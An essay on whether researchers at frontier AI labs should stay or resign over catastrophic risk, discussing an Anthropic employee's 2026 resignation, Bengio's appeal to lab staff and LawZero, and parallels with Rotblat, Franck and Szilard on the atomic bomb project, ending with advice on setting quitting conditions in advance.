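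An employee's sincere belief that their job does good is weak evidence that it does, because labs select for that belief. Suppose a job does net harm and 20 people consider taking it. If each has an independent 1 in 10 chance of wrongly concluding that it does good, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. The lab will probably fill the post with someone who sincerely believes in it, even though nearly all the candidates saw the harm. In 2016 Nick Bostrom and colleagues named a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. Someone who has decided that capabilities work is good for the world should therefore find out how many equally informed people decided the opposite, and give their view some weight.

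The capabilities researcher conceded that critics could fairly accuse many lab employees of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious moral failing. But the researcher thought most people would fail in the same way, and that the people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century were likewise not unusually wicked. One reply was that most people don't fail like this, because they never seek work that gives them so much power over others. On this view, a person clever enough to gain such power has a duty to learn what it does before using it. That seems right. The experiments on obedience suggested that a failing can be common without being excusable, and it may be less excusable in people who sought out the position and are highly paid for it.

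Some staff may have the facts right but be mistaken about values. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would end all death from disease and old age, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million deaths, or roughly 7 per cent of the people now alive. Somebody who cares only about people alive today might conclude that the delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 7 percentage points. Somebody who also cares about future generations would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction.

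Philosophers disagree about whether a mistaken moral view excuses the person who acts on it. Rosen holds that someone who is sincerely wrong about what matters may be blameless. Elizabeth Harman argued in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) that such a mistake normally doesn't excuse people, because holding the view can itself show that they don't care enough about what matters. Harman's position is more convincing when the mistake is to ignore other people's interests. But thoughtful people disagree about how much weight to give future generations, and it would be harsh to blame someone merely for getting such a hard question wrong. It would be fairer to ask why that person's answer should decide the matter for everyone else.

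Coxon told Booth that he definitely regretted his work on AI capabilities, but said that the world had looked very different three years earlier and that it takes time to absorb emotionally that the whole thing may go wrong. These points lessen his blame a little. Altman and Amodei signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in 2023, so the warning was public when he started, but the evidence was thinner then, and few 24-year-olds would have given up such a career because of it. This excuse would have grown weaker with each year he stayed on.

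### Bengio's appeal to leave

In his letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio asks lab staff to consider honestly whether they should go on contributing to work that could end in catastrophe. He writes that he doesn't mean to pass judgement on people who stay, and he grants that they have real reasons for staying, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public does. Some critics of the labs, by contrast, want the public to treat lab staff as evil until they resign and denounce their employers.

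He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the claims that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and that each American company must reach it before the others, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He quotes Coxon's description of his colleagues' fatalism and replies that each of them has a choice.

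The letter is also a recruitment appeal. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it, and that it lacks time "and people like you". He therefore has an interest in whether researchers leave their labs, but he is open about it, and LawZero has no shareholders. Recruiting for LawZero also makes his appeal more useful, because researchers who leave a lab need somewhere else to work.

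In the earlier example, the safety engineer reduced the risk of catastrophe by 1 millionth overall if she joined the lab, after subtracting 4 millionths for the work she gave up at an independent organisation. If she could do 6 millionths of good at LawZero, the total would be 10 − 3 − 2 − 6 = −1, and she should go to LawZero instead. But Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics worry LawZero's design may come too late to matter, because the labs are advancing so fast and are so expensive to match. If her work at LawZero would then be worth only 1 millionth, the total for joining the lab would be +4. Researchers who know both the labs and the design can judge this better than outsiders, though they will disagree with one another.

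In the letter, Bengio declines to judge those who stay, yet he also writes that people who truly prioritise safety should leave, which implies that those who stay don't. Marks is a counterexample, and so was an alignment researcher at OpenAI who said in the 2025 debate that he worked there because he took the risk seriously. He added that comparisons with Nazi officials had only made him less willing to talk to the critics. One critic replied that he respected lab employees who treat their position as a momentous responsibility and accept that their mistakes could do unprecedented harm. Bengio could have made the same distinction. He is more persuasive when he addresses people whose safety work no longer changes what their company does.

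### What leaving achieves and what it costs

When a researcher resigns, her employer loses her labour, which matters more if her skills are scarce. Losing one pretraining researcher with four months' service probably delayed Anthropic very little. Resigning also ends her part in the lab's later work, but it doesn't undo what she has already done, since the models she helped to train remain in use and their successors build on them. If that work was wrong, she may still have a duty to help repair the damage. Coxon seems to accept this, as he told Booth that he hopes to help the public understand where AI is heading.

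The largest effect of Coxon's resignation was the publicity. According to paddo, his thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the thread Jan Leike posted when he left OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that politicians of both parties reacted at once, and that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, which made it hard to dismiss the thread as marketing. He had also worked on capabilities, so readers couldn't assume that it was his job to worry about risk.

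Coxon's colleagues helped produce this effect. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people still at the company confirmed what he said. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called it "broadly accurate". Coxon would have had fewer insiders to back him up if Hubinger and Marks had resigned a month earlier, and they might have had no reason to speak if he had stayed. Staff who leave can draw attention to a problem, and those who stay can vouch for them if the company lets them. Anthropic's staff could do this openly, whereas some former OpenAI staff describe a more fearful atmosphere at their company.

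A person who leaves loses her influence over later decisions and her knowledge of what the company is doing. Coxon can describe Anthropic as it was in September 2026, but within a year much of what he knows will be out of date. Hubinger would give up more by leaving, because he leads a team and hears about problems early. Senior safety staff therefore have a stronger case for staying than junior capabilities staff do, but their influence also makes them more responsible if they stay and don't use it.

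The people who care most about the danger are also the most likely to leave, and their replacements may care less. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and needs at least 80 of them for a training run. If 30 would refuse to start a run they thought reckless, they can stop it. But if 15 of them resign over the preceding year and the lab replaces them with people who wouldn't refuse, the remaining 15 can't stop it. Those who left one at a time would have achieved more by staying until they could refuse together. This assumes that all 30 really would refuse. If they are more likely to put their heads down, as Coxon says his colleagues did, they would end up working on the next model while they waited for the right moment.

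### Rotblat, Franck and Szilard

Scientists on the atomic bomb project faced a similar choice. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began to study the bomb in Britain in 1939 because he feared that Hitler would build one and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. In early 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their project. That removed his reason for working on the bomb, so he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

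Historians usually describe Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about its use could wait until they knew. Some hoped it would save American lives, and a few feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples about it and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure couldn't influence them. The army tested the first bomb less than seven months later.

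At the project's laboratory in Chicago, other scientists stayed and objected. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and start an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries. A panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, gathered about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, the army held it up, and there is no sign that Truman saw it before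 the bomb fell on Hiroshima.

Neither leaving nor staying prevented the bombing, so the comparison can't show which works better, but it does show that each suits a different stage of a project. Rotblat left while Los Alamos still had most of a year's work to do, when withdrawing his labour could have mattered if others had done the same. By the summer of 1945 the Chicago scientists had finished most of their part, so Franck and Szilard had little labour left to withdraw, and their standing as insiders was more valuable. The scientists continued to use their arguments after the bombing, publishing the Franck Report in 1946 while campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy. Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

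Rotblat helped build the bomb for most of a year, but he stopped once he could no longer justify it. Franck and Szilard stayed on the project and could say that they did what they could to change its outcome. Edward Teller, who declined to circulate Szilard's petition at Los Alamos, told Szilard that the work was so terrible that no amount of protest would save their souls. Teller was right that protest doesn't cancel a contribution, but if he meant that it makes no difference, he was wrong, because someone who objects to a misuse of her work has at least not joined in choosing it.

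Rotblat's example is of limited help to lab staff. Germany had given up on building a bomb by the time he left the Manhattan Project, but the AI labs' rivals are still competing. The staff's situation would be closer to his if they had joined because a less careful company was ahead, and found some years later that their own lab was leading and setting the pace. They should then ask, as he did, whether the reason they gave for joining still holds.

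### Deciding in advance when to quit

Rotblat had an unusually clear signal, because a single piece of news removed his reason for staying. A lab employee's reasons are more likely to weaken gradually. Suppose she joins willing to accept a 2 per cent chance that a new model causes a disaster, and with each release she gets used to a risk a tenth higher than the last. After ten releases she accepts a risk of 2 × 1.1^10, or about 5 per cent, without having made a large concession at any point. NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals in much the same way. By the tenth release, the employee also has friends at the company, a mortgage and more shares, which make it harder to leave.

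One remedy is for her to write down, before she joins, what would make her leave. She would then judge the company by standards she set before she had anything to lose. The conditions should be events she could recognise without much interpretation. She might resign if the leadership releases a model against its own safety team's written advice, if it stops outside evaluators from publishing their findings, or if rivals agree to a slowdown that inspectors can verify and her company refuses to join. She should give the list to a friend outside the company who will ask her about it. Franck did something similar when he joined the bomb project, on the condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to somebody at the highest level if America was about to get it first.

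Franck's case also shows the weakness of a condition about being heard, which an employer can meet much more easily than a condition about what it does. His committee's report reached the government and changed nothing, and he had not said what he would do if that happened.

Conditions about conduct have problems of their own. She will fail to foresee many of the events that ought to make her leave, and some breaches will be hidden from her. Leaders can also avoid technically breaching a condition, for instance by asking the safety team for its advice orally so that there is never a written warning to ignore. Even after a clear breach, leaving at once could be foolish, say if she is a month from finishing a test that could stop a dangerous release. But if she allows herself exceptions, she will find one whenever she wants to stay. She could require the friend to agree to any exception, and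 set a date on which it ends.

A less obvious problem with the list is that someone who has promised to leave if certain things happen may feel entitled to stay as long as they don't, even if the case for her job has collapsed for some other reason. The list puts the burden of proof on leaving when it should be on staying, much as NASA and Thiokol managers asked engineers to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe. She can correct this by also choosing a date each year on which she will resign unless she can write down a reason for staying that would have satisfied her when she joined.
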